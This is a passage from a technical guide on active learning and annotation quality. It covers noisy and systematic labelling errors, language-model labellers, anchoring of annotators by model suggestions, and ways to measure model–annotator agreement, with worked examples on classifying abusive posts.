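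A better search allows for the possibility that any answer is wrong. Castro and Nowak describe one such method, *probabilistic bisection*, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*. It is based on an idea of Horstein's. The program gives every possible line a probability and has the annotator label the post that splits the total probability in half. If the assumed error rate is 10%, the program then multiplies the probability of each line that fits the answer by 0.9 and the probability of every other line by 0.1, and rescales them all to add up to 1.

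After the mistake at 50, the program still gives a 10% probability to lines above 50. It next asks about the posts scoring 28, 40 and 47, and the annotator correctly answers "not abusive" each time. These answers raise the probability of a line above 50 to 18%, 32% and then 58%. The search therefore recovers without anyone noticing the mistake, and the fifth question is about the post scoring 57.

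### Random, boundary-concentrated and systematic errors

Probabilistic bisection and majority votes both assume that a second answer provides new evidence. How much it provides depends on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Example | Error rate after a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The annotator hits the wrong key on 10% of posts of every kind | 2.8% |
| Boundary-concentrated | The annotator wavers on posts scoring 55 to 64 and gets 40% of them wrong | 35% |
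| Systematic | The annotator always takes mock compliments for real ones | 100%, as before |

Repeating a question is a slow way to correct errors that are concentrated near the boundary. With a 40% error rate, it takes about 40 answers to the same question before the majority is wrong only 10% of the time. Errors near the boundary are common in searches of this kind. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) points out that comparing a candidate with the target is often hardest when the two are close.

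Halving also runs into these errors far more often than random labelling does. In the original search, four of the six questions (63, 57, 60 and 59) were about posts in the difficult range. Six posts chosen at random would include 0.6 such posts on average. But if the annotator is reliable outside that range, errors inside it can't put the final cut more than five points from the true one. The random slip at 50 moved the cut by ten points, and a slip at 75 would have moved it by 16.

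An annotator who makes a systematic error still looks consistent. If they mislabel mock compliments the same way each time, the model becomes increasingly confident in the wrong rule.

### What the theory proves

Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, work out how much an algorithm can gain by choosing its questions when answers are unreliable. The posts lie on a line, and η(x) is the probability that the annotator calls a post with score x abusive. The true boundary θ is the score at which η crosses 1/2. Near it, up to constant factors,

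|η(x) − 1/2| ≈ |x − θ|^(κ−1)

The exponent κ describes how quickly answers become reliable as x moves away from the boundary. With κ = 1, η jumps at the boundary, so even posts right beside it get the correct label well over half the time. With κ = 2, the chance of a correct label exceeds one half by an amount proportional to the post's distance from the boundary. As κ increases, the band of posts whose labels are close to coin flips gets wider.

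They measure success by *excess error*, the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best possible one. For κ above 1, the excess error after n labels can shrink no faster than n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) if the algorithm chooses the questions, and n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) if the questions are picked at random. They also give an algorithm that nearly reaches the first rate. For κ = 1, the excess error with chosen questions is at most √2 × e^(−nc²/2), where c is how far the probability of a correct answer exceeds 1/2. With random questions, it shrinks only at the rate 1/n.

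These rates imply the following costs for cutting excess error to a tenth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| κ | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with 10% of answers wrong | about 29 more labels | 10 times as many labels |
| 2 | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 3 | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| 10 | 63 times as many | 79 times as many |
| Approaching infinity | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |

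Halving thus keeps most of its advantage when errors are random, but loses it as errors concentrate at the boundary. Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most relevant case in practice, and choosing which examples to label still helps considerably in that case.

Excess error understates how hard it is to put the line in the right place, because it gives little weight to mistakes near the boundary, where even the best classifier often disagrees with the labels. With κ = 2, excess error is proportional to the square of the distance between the model's line and the true one. Cutting that distance to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many labels if the examples are chosen, or 1,000 times as many if they are random.

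The guarantees are also weaker for realistic concepts. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) notes that the improved rate for thresholds relied on knowing how the noise behaves, which a task owner rarely knows. The advantage of choosing which examples to label shrinks as features are added. With ten features, κ = 1, and a boundary assumed only not to be too steep, Castro and Nowak's formulas imply that halving the excess error takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many labels if the examples are chosen, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many if they are random.

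None of this covers systematic errors, because the theory defines the boundary by the labels. If annotators nearly always call mock compliments harmless, then "harmless" is correct under the theory, and a perfect algorithm will converge on it.

### Items that nobody can label reliably

A model can be uncertain about an example because it has more to learn, or because the example has no clear answer. Uncertainty sampling selects both kinds of example, and it may keep selecting the unclear ones because more labels don't reduce the model's uncertainty about them.

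*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration of a related problem. It tested eight selection methods on four datasets, using five models that answer questions about photographs, and found little or no improvement over random selection. The cause seemed to be *collective outliers*, groups of similar examples that the models could not learn. Some questions required outside knowledge or reading text in the photograph. Others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" for a shelf with several objects.

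In one large dataset, such examples made up 25–30% of the pool, and the selection methods chose many of them early. With the hardest-to-learn half of the pool removed, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less.

This explained the problem but did not solve it, because the researchers identified the outliers by training on the labels of the entire pool. Each round also added a tenth of the pool, up to 90,000 questions at a time, far more than the 100 images a person might label. Many of the outliers reflected the limits of models at the time, such as being unable to read a sign in a photograph, which current models can do. However, no model can tell which object on a shelf an ambiguous question refers to.

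Evidence from actual annotators comes from Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. Nine or ten crowd workers labelled each of 3,000 news articles, 3,000 consumer complaints and 3,000 film plots. The researchers then replayed these labels in simulated loops. Two of their methods assigned each example to a random worker and differed only in whether they chose examples at random or by entropy. The reported counts give these shares of correctly labelled examples:

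| Dataset | Examples chosen at random | Examples chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film genres | 57% | 50% |

The most uncertain examples were therefore harder for people too, though the difference was modest, at five to seven percentage points. Entropy selection was significantly worse than random selection on news and films, but not on complaints.

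*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) tested whether errors on difficult examples harm the loop more than random errors at the same rate. It compared margin sampling with random sampling on three datasets of numerical measurements with yes-or-no labels. With clean labels, margin sampling raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the course of learning. Errors concentrated on difficult examples reduced this advantage more than random errors did at six of eight error rates on a breast cancer dataset, but at none on the other two datasets. Even with 30% of labels wrong, margin sampling was never worse than random sampling on average. These errors were simulated, so the results may not hold for real annotation errors.

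### When a model supplies the labels

Language models now provide the labels in many loops, and their errors are more likely to be systematic. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model labels on German TikTok comments that might be hostile to immigrants. Each loop started with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds. The researchers tried four selection methods with four classifiers and repeated every run ten times.

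They conclude that no method reliably beat random selection. This slightly understates the performance of entropy, which had the best average performance in 11 of 12 combinations of classifier and label source, but by only about 0.01 in F1. With human labels, its final F1 was higher than that of random selection for all four classifiers, by 0.002 to 0.026. With labels from GPT-5.2, the difference ranged from −0.026 to +0.019. A model had already filtered the pool for comments about immigration, which probably limited how much selection could improve the results.

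The errors were concentrated in particular topics. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 applied the "anti-immigrant" label 49 percentage points more often than people did, and every other model setup tested also overused it, by 45 to 63 points. Asking the same model again or asking the other model would not have corrected this.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.9 after training on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels, compared with 2–14% after training on human labels. Uncertainty sampling would rarely send these errors to a person for review. Even so, the 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels cost $28 and in three of four cases produced better classifiers than 3,800 human labels costing $316, so cheap labels can be worth using if someone checks where they are wrong.

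### Labels from an old definition

A change in the annotator's definition makes more labels wrong in a loop because the loop collects many of its labels near the annotator's line. Suppose a project has 600 labels, half on posts spread evenly over a 100-point scale and half on posts that uncertainty sampling chose between 50 and 70. If the annotator then lowers their line from 60 to 55, about 90 labels become wrong, 75 of them from the selected half. If all 600 posts had been spread evenly, about 30 would be wrong.

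New labels between 55 and 60 now contradict old ones. The model becomes less certain about that range, so uncertainty sampling sends more posts from it, and the annotator needs about 90 new labels to match the old ones. Deleting the old labels in the range would take much less work, since a few new ones would then be enough. But somebody has to know that the definition changed, because the program can't distinguish a changed definition from an annotator who wavers.

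### Data that suit the model that chose them

Labelled data often stay in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. The new model may be uncertain about different examples, and the old selection does not represent the whole pool, so the new model could learn less from it than from a random sample.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, compared training data selected by a model with random data, using three kinds of text classifier on four datasets. When the same model selected the data and learned from them, its accuracy was higher than with random data in 17 of 24 comparisons. When one model selected the data and another learned from them, accuracy was higher in 20 of 48 comparisons and lower in 27. Many of the differences were under one percentage point.

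Selected data seem to transfer better between pretrained models. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) used data selected with one model to train another, choosing from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They tested 72 combinations of dataset, selection method and model pair. The selected data were significantly better than random data in 40 cases, worse in 17 and no different in 15. When performance on the first 500 labels was excluded, they were better in 56 cases and worse in 5. Of the 17 bad transfers, 11 used entropy to select data and 2 used BADGE, which also selects for variety.

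The risk therefore seems greatest for small projects, which are also the most likely to want active learning. It may also depend on the task. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that BERT and ELECTRA could not replace each other as the selecting model when the task was marking names in news stories. All these experiments used the datasets' existing labels. In a real project, the successor model would also inherit an unusually large share of borderline examples, along with any errors people made in labeling them.

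### Asking again

Repeating every question is wasteful. At a 10% error rate, two extra answers on each of 100 examples would correct about seven labels, while the same 200 answers could label 200 new examples. It makes more sense to repeat the questions whose answers most affect the result. In the failed halving search, the final line depended on a single "abusive" label, at 50. Asking about that post once more would have exposed the mistake 90% of the time.

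Totakura and colleagues conclude that relabelling examples with several workers tends to work better than looking for the best worker for each example. Their results support this only weakly. Every loop began with 500 correct labels, and the relabelling method that did best on film plots added only about four examples per round, three of them correct. A rival method added about 28, fewer than half of them correct, and did worst. This may show mainly that adding almost nothing to a clean dataset is better than adding many wrong labels. On news articles, two of the three best methods had fewer than 40% of their labels correct, so label accuracy cannot explain the ranking there.

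Relabelling is still a sensible precaution with neural networks, which *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) describes as prone to memorising wrong labels. Another option is to leave the suspect label aside and ask about a similar example. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, do this for methods that choose examples to cover the whole pool:

1. Train several simple classifiers on different parts of the labelled data. Mark a label as suspect if fewer than half of the classifiers agree with it. (The researchers also offer a more elaborate filter.)
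2. Treat the area around a suspect example as not yet covered.
3. Choose new examples from the uncovered areas, and repeat.

Since difficult examples tend to cluster, one version of the method gives less weight to areas with suspect labels, so that the loop does not keep returning to examples nobody can label. The method improved results on several image datasets, but it assumes that a wrong label differs from the labels of similar examples. If a whole cluster of mock compliments has the same wrong label, the method misses the error. It may also flag the first correctly labelled post that quotes a slur to condemn it, because the posts most similar to it are abusive.

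*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) limits errors in advance by choosing the most informative examples while capping expected label noise. This requires a good estimate of which annotators will mislabel which examples. In the paper's test with crowd data, most of the labels came from a model of the workers rather than from the workers.

### Random items and "unsure" answers

Random items, which help to find blind spots, can also expose an earlier labelling mistake. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that mostly selects texts a language model has probably mislabelled, but chooses 10% uniformly at random for stability. In the failed halving search, about 9% of posts would reveal the mistake, so roughly 24 random questions would give a 90% chance of hitting one. If one question in ten is random, that means about 240 questions in total. Random items are therefore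 a useful safeguard in a long project but too slow for a short one. They also give a later model some data that the earlier model did not choose.

An "unsure" button lets annotators avoid guessing. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) notes that both abstentions and wrong answers might become more frequent near a threshold, in which case a cluster of "unsure" answers would help locate the boundary. But people often don't know when they are wrong. Totakura and colleagues' workers could decline to label an example but did so only 3–8% of the time, although their average accuracy ranged from 56% to 79%. The simulated loops also discarded these abstentions. It would be better to record them and stop selecting similar examples until someone has clarified the definition.

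### Which items more labels can settle

A few independent answers can help separate slips from real ambiguity. Suppose five people each choose between two labels for a post. They will split three to two only about 8% of the time if each has a 90% chance of choosing the correct label, but about 63% of the time if each is equally likely to choose either. A project could therefore accept clear majorities and send three-to-two splits to the task owner, who can add a rule to the codebook or exclude such posts from training.

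Models can do some of this sorting more cheaply. *Verification and Co-Alignment via Heterogeneous Consistency for Preference-Aligned LLM Annotations* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2026) compares a language model's labels with those of a small model that relies on similarity to a user's own examples. The language model is much less accurate where the two disagree. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) uses disagreement among several language models to flag unreliable labels. Neither approach can flag a mistake that all the models make, as they did on the border control comments.

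People can share a mistake too. All of Totakura and colleagues' workers mislabelled the same 89 of the 3,000 news articles. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been far below one. One of these articles reported that currency traders were pessimistic about the dollar. Its official label was "world", but nine workers chose "business" and one chose "sports". "Business" seems reasonable, so the categories may be at fault. Totakura and colleagues suggest letting annotators give a second choice, which might at least show that two categories overlap.

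Unanimous labels can still be wrong, so the task owner should check a few of them without seeing the crowd's answers. In the TikTok study, an expert who relabelled 120 comments this way agreed with 96.3% of the crowd's unanimous labels.

When such a check finds a systematic error, changing the question can correct it even if repeating the question does not. Hakimi and colleagues first had GPT-5.2 decide in one step whether a comment was anti-immigrant. They then split the decision into two questions, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. On comments about welfare and economic competition, the model had applied the label 28.7 percentage points more often than people did, and the two questions reduced the gap to 0.7 points. They brought no improvement on comments about border control, so those would still need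 human labels.

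## How a model's suggestions influence annotators

Many annotation tools show the model's answer before the annotator gives theirs. For example, Mocha suggests a label for each edited sentence, and other tools add a reason or propose a new rule for the codebook. Seeing the suggestion can change the annotator's answer through *anchoring*, the pull of a suggested or earlier answer on a later judgement. When an annotator accepts a suggestion because of anchoring, agreement with the model rises even if the model has learned nothing about what the annotator means.

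### False agreement

Suppose an annotator working alone would give the same label as the model on 70% of posts. The tool now shows the model's label first, and the annotator accepts it on half of the remaining posts. Measured agreement becomes

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

although neither the model nor the annotator's concept has changed. In general, measured agreement is a + (1 − a)r, where a is the independent agreement and r is the share of would-be disagreements on which the annotator gives way. The 85% alone doesn't reveal a, since an annotator who never gives way and really agrees on 85% of posts produces the same figure.

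Suggestions also raise agreement between annotators. Suppose two people label a yes-or-no concept, and each independently matches the model on 70% of posts. Without seeing the model's suggestions, they agree with each other on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of posts. If both see the suggestions and each adopts the model's label in half the cases where they would have disagreed with it, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. A team could easily mistake this increase for the effect of clearer guidelines.

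Some researchers now allow for the influence of a model's suggestions when they report human checks of its labels. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three people reviewed 60 labels from a GPT-6 model and changed none of them. The paper calls this "unanimous human confirmation" and says the review is not a study of independent agreement. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) treats its measured precision as an upper bound because its auditors made their reference labels by correcting a model's output.

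### When accepted suggestions become training data

Suppose the disputed posts, 300 out of 1,000, are all mock compliments that the model calls harmless and the annotator, working alone, would call abusive. If the annotator accepts the model's suggestion on 40% of them, 120 are labelled harmless and 180 abusive. A retrained model that picks the more common label for this kind of post will correctly call them abusive. But if the annotator accepts 60%, 180 are labelled harmless and 120 abusive, and the retrained model calls them all harmless again. Every later round repeats the first, with measured agreement at 88% while independent agreement remains at 70%.

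Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse a similar process in which a model's own labels make up part of its later training data. In their example, photographs show health workers who could be either nurses or doctors, and two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse". A classifier that always picks the likelier label calls everyone a nurse, and its labels make the next training set even more lopsided. They prove that the bias added over any number of rounds is at most

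(m + k)/m × δ

where each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and δ limits how far a model's bias can differ from that of its training data. If the model supplies 900 of every 1,000 new labels, the limit is 10δ. If it supplies half, the limit is 2δ.

Fresh human labels therefore keep the process stable only if people give them independently. A label that an annotator accepts out of deference to the model belongs in k, even though the project's records would count it in m.

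### An experiment with subjective labels

The most direct evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a study of 410 crowd workers according to the full paper, or 350 according to the published version's abstract. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

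| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

The majority rule probably makes the shift look larger than it was for each worker. If every worker independently had a 45% chance of choosing a label that GPT-4 suggested, a majority would choose it 41% of the time. If each worker's chance rose to 70%, a majority would choose it 84% of the time. That would mean workers accepted a little under half of the suggested labels they would otherwise have left out, close to the rate in the example above.

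Suggestions did not save time. Workers who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain some of the delay. These workers still reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers who saw no suggestions, so they hadn't stopped paying attention altogether.

Using such labels to evaluate the model that suggested them can inflate its score, as the last row of the table shows. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its F1 rose by 0.32 because people had moved towards its answers. Llama 3.1's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 for the same reason. A second model would have been a poor check, since GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other (0.62) better than either set matched the unassisted workers' labels.

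The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the community. Unassisted workers found 4 quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which moved data from the rarest of three personal motivations to a tie for second.

None of this shows that the assisted labels were worse. Unassisted workers agreed only poorly to moderately with one another, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes they had missed. But the project was meant to find out what people saw in these conversations, and the assisted labels don't let us separate that from what GPT-4 suggested.

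### What suggestions are good for

Suggestions save the most time when a model can do most of a long, tedious task correctly. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), people marked the grammatical structure of sentences. Starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a program's output, and the corrected work was just as accurate. Suggestions save much less time when an annotator is checking a short quote for one theme, because the annotator has to read the quote either way.

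A model can also catch things people overlook. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled what each text reveals about its speaker and could apply several labels per text. An expert later reviewed texts where the annotators and the model disagreed. Judged against the expert's labels, the annotators were usually right when they applied a label (precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels), but they often found only about half the cases where it belonged. Recall on ordinary texts was probably higher, because the reviewed texts were chosen for disagreement.

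Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, report the most favourable results for labelling opinions. In their study, 21 students sorted tweets by attitude to government measures. On tweets that experts had already labelled, students were right 71% of the time without suggestions, 91% with suggestions from a model trained on the experts' labels, and 83% with suggestions from a version that kept learning from each student.

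The suggestions were unusually accurate on these test tweets because the tweets came from the same 200 that had supplied the model's training data. On them, 94–97% of suggestions were right, compared with 68% in a separate test on held-out tweets. A student who accepted every suggestion would have been more accurate than all three groups. But students accepted only about 70% overall, and the rate didn't rise with practice, so most were not accepting them automatically. The researchers excluded one student who was, spending less than a second on each tweet. The study also shows how anchoring can help a task owner. If the model has learned the owner's concept, annotators who follow its suggestions move towards the intended meaning.

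### Telling reflection from deference

Where correct answers exist, researchers can compare people's accuracy with and without suggestions, separately for right and wrong suggestions. Right suggestions should improve accuracy both for people who reflect on them and for people who defer to them, but wrong suggestions should lower accuracy only for those who defer.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison from Google DeepMind. Raters checked facts in AI-written sentences, either alone or with one of nine kinds of help. The analysis used 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

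| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

Showing evidence alone was the only kind of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. An annotation tool could likewise highlight the important words in a post, or show similar posts the annotator has already labelled, without proposing a label.

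A model's explanations don't reliably keep people from accepting a wrong label. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that explanations made fact-checking faster and more accurate overall, but when an explanation was wrong, people were less accurate than they were without help. Explanations help more if they expose the mistake. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people relied less on an AI's wrong route when the explanation highlighted where it went over a wall. A model's explanation for labeling a post abusive seldom contains such an obvious error.

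Expertise only partly protects annotators from a model's wrong suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested judgements about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw it were wrong 66% of the time, and crowd workers who saw it were wrong 75.5% of the time. Both groups made fewer such errors without AI suggestions.

When a concept is subjective, there may be no agreed answer to judge a suggestion against. A project can instead randomly suggest "abusive" to some annotators and "not abusive" to others for the same borderline post. If each group tends to choose the label it saw, the suggestions are influencing the answers. The project can also check whether a change in an annotator's labeling lasts. An annotator who has come to see a real difference between using a slur and quoting one should apply it to new posts without a suggestion, and should be able to explain it.

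### Safeguards

**Answering first.** The annotator can record a label before seeing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* used this order. The human auditor for *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how accurately models estimate their own limits, also labelled items with the automated scores hidden, and settled disagreements in a separate pass. The project then has an uninfluenced label for every item and can see which labels the annotator changed. But this loses most of the time that the model's suggestions would save, and it may not improve the final answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes the same order for accountants, notes that people might become anchored to their own first mistake. Answering first is still the best choice for labels that will be used to test a model, because the first answers are usable even if the final ones are no better.

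**Hiding some suggestions.** A cheaper option is to hide the suggestion on a random share of items. Suppose a project hides it on 200 of 1,000 posts and finds 70% agreement on those posts and 85% on the rest. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the project can be fairly sure that suggestions are changing answers. It can also estimate r as 0.15/0.30, or one half. The posts have to be chosen at random, because hiding suggestions only on easy posts would mask the effect.

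The random share can also support accurate estimates for the whole collection. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines many model labels with a few human ones. Its estimates stay valid even when the models are biased, because people label a random selection of items. Those people need to work without suggestions, or their labels will reflect the models' bias. Hiding some suggestions does not reduce deference on the items where they still appear.

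In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose secretly inserting mistakes into an AI's advice to see whether people notice. They warn that this can hurt morale or make people reject good advice. In annotation, someone also has to remove the items with planted mistakes before training.

Annotators catch some kinds of model mistakes much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked supposed AI readings of greenhouse gas figures in company reports. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions they had been given. A drill made of typing errors would therefore be a poor test of whether annotators notice when a model misapplies a concept. Everyone in the study saw suggestions,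 so some of the missed errors may be due to difficult tables rather than deference.

In the same experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Requiring people to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion led to fewer rejections, so a tool should make rejecting a label as easy as accepting it. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, which is a reason not to leave all the checking to the model's developers.

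**Showing the case for each label.** In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal posts and choose the German law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. The main accuracy tests excluded the third group.

| Form of help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
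|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

At these rates, a single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The small difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, so the true break-even point may be higher.

Offering alternatives does not by itself keep annotators from adopting a model's wrong suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues also tried showing two full AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them.

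A safeguard that works at the start of a project may need replacing later. When Jain and colleagues repeated their tests after the raters had gained practice, showing evidence no longer improved accuracy. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than when they worked alone.

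## How to measure whether model and annotator mean the same

Labels that people give without seeing the model's answers are the right ones to test the model against. The model can still score well on them while disagreeing with the annotator about the concept, because most items lie far from both the model's boundary for the concept and the annotator's, and the two agree on those items even if their boundaries differ.

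### Average accuracy and accuracy at the boundary

Suppose 90% of posts are easy and the model agrees with the annotator on 99% of them. The other 10% are borderline, and agreement there is 60%. Overall agreement is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951

Suppose 10% of posts are borderline, and a model agrees with the annotator on 99% of the easy posts and 60% of the borderline ones. Its overall agreement is 95.1%, even though 60% is not much better than tossing a coin for a yes-or-no concept. A second model that agrees on 96% of easy posts and 90% of borderline ones scores 95.4%. The averages are almost the same, but only the second model has learned roughly where the annotator draws the line.

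A random test also measures the 60% figure poorly. Among 200 random posts, about 20 will be borderline, so the figure's margin of error is about 21 percentage points. A team that cares about the boundary has to seek out borderline posts and report the results on them separately.

### The ceiling set by self-agreement

A model can't match labels perfectly if the annotator doesn't repeat them. If a person's views are stable and their slips are independent, with the same error rate e on every yes-or-no item, two labels differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Self-agreement is therefore

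s = 1 − 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(2s − 1)) / 2

For the machine-learning experts who gave web pages the same label in two sessions 81.7% of the time, e is about 0.10. A model that captured their stable intention exactly would match about 90% of the labels from either session. This ceiling is higher than 81.7% because only the experts' labels can contain slips when they are compared with the model's, while both sets can when the two sessions are compared.

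The formula assumes that every page is equally easy to mislabel. If the experts were instead certain about 63.4% of the pages and tossed a coin for the rest, they would still repeat 81.7% of their labels. But no model can predict a coin toss, so the ceiling would be only 81.7%. Other mixtures of easy and hard pages give ceilings between this figure and the formula's. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) also finds that an informal human ceiling depends substantially on how it is estimated. In that paper, a classifier counts as reaching a given share of the ceiling only if it does so at the conservative end of the estimates.

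The estimate fails if the person's definition changed between sessions. If the experts made no slips and changed labels only because their definition changed, a model that learned the new definition would score 100% on the second session's labels and 81.7% on the first session's. If the new definition changed the intended label of only 10% of pages, slips of about 5.5% per session would explain the remaining changes. The ceiling for the second session would then be about 94.5%, so a team that assumed 90% would set its target too low.

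A score above the ceiling is a warning, because the model may have learned the annotator's mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset paper on detecting when Tamil speakers on the telephone have finished a turn, makes this point about its own labels. Label accuracy was 99.3% on clips where two sources of evidence agreed and 93.5% on disputed clips, or 97.1% overall. The best model scored 86.13%, so label errors did not limit its score. The 97.1% figure comes from 197 clips checked by one listener, who got three of them wrong.

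When several annotators label the same data, a model can match the majority label and still contradict many individual annotators. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes *disagreement deconvolution*, a method that scores a model against an estimate of each annotator's stable opinion. Scoring models this way lowered their reported performance, drastically in some tasks.

### Three sources of test labels

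One way to measure agreement is to have a person label new items after their definition has settled, then compare the classifier's labels with theirs. The Agile Deliberation study did this with images that had played no part in shaping the definition, so it measured how well the classifier matched the meaning the person ended up with. Wang and colleagues reported F1 because participants' definitions made the labels unbalanced, which makes plain accuracy misleading.

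The session itself may bias the test labels, because people may have adopted the system's distinctions by the time they label the test images. Comparing these with a few labels collected before the session would show how much the person's concept changed, but not whether it improved. It can also be hard to tell when a definition has settled. When the sessions ended, the classifiers' F1 was trending upward but still fluctuating from round to round.

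Mocha's evaluation used each participant's own final labels as the standard. This requires no extra labelling and measures whether the model can reproduce the person's final labels, including any corrections. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that classifiers agreed with their own users (average kappa 0.76 for business reviews and 0.87 for tales) more than users agreed with one another (0.67 and 0.41). This is consistent with the classifiers having learned individual meanings. But the users had given these labels while looking at the model's rules and suggestions, so part of the agreement may have come from users shifting their judgments towards the model's.

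This problem is *test-set circularity*, in which the model being tested has influenced the labels used to test it. It can inflate scores most where the model and people disagree most. In the study of Covid-19 conversations, Schroeder and colleagues report that GPT-4's F1 on the theme of trust and rapport with community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82 when GPT-4 had influenced the labels. On discussion of life after the pandemic, where GPT-4 already matched people well, it stayed at 0.81. Low scores have more room to rise, but the inflation still made GPT-4 appear to agree with people on a theme where they clearly differed.

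Holding back some of the loop's labels from training stops the model from memorising them, but it doesn't remove the circularity. Stretcu and colleagues rejected this for Agile Modeling because the held-back images would resemble the training images and include no new kinds of case, so testing on them would overestimate the model's performance.

Agile Modeling built its test sets by sampling evenly across model scores. It took 20 images from each tenth of the score range for every model it compared, because the concepts were so rare that a random sample would have contained almost no positives. The combined test sets had 556 to 832 images per concept, of which 27% to 67% were positive.

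This design measures how well a model separates positives from negatives over its whole range of scores, including the uncertain middle. But it gives far too much weight to rare scores, because an image from the top band counts as much as one from the bottom band, even if the bottom band is thousands of times larger. Combining samples from several models may also favour models that make similar predictions.

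### Reweighting a stratified sample

A team can correct for uneven sampling if it knows how many items each band contains. If band h has N_h items and the team labels n_h of them at random, each label stands for N_h / n_h items. The estimated accuracy on natural data is

Σ (N_h / N) × a_h

where N is the total number of items and a_h is the accuracy on the labelled items in band h. This is a form of the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which divides each result by the item's chance of entering the sample.

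Suppose a forum has 100,000 posts, and a task owner labels 100 from each of three bands. The model flags a post if its score is above 0.5.

| Model's score | Posts in band | Posts each label stands for | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 90,000 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 8,000 | 80 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Above 0.9 | 2,000 | 20 | 96 | 4 | 0 |

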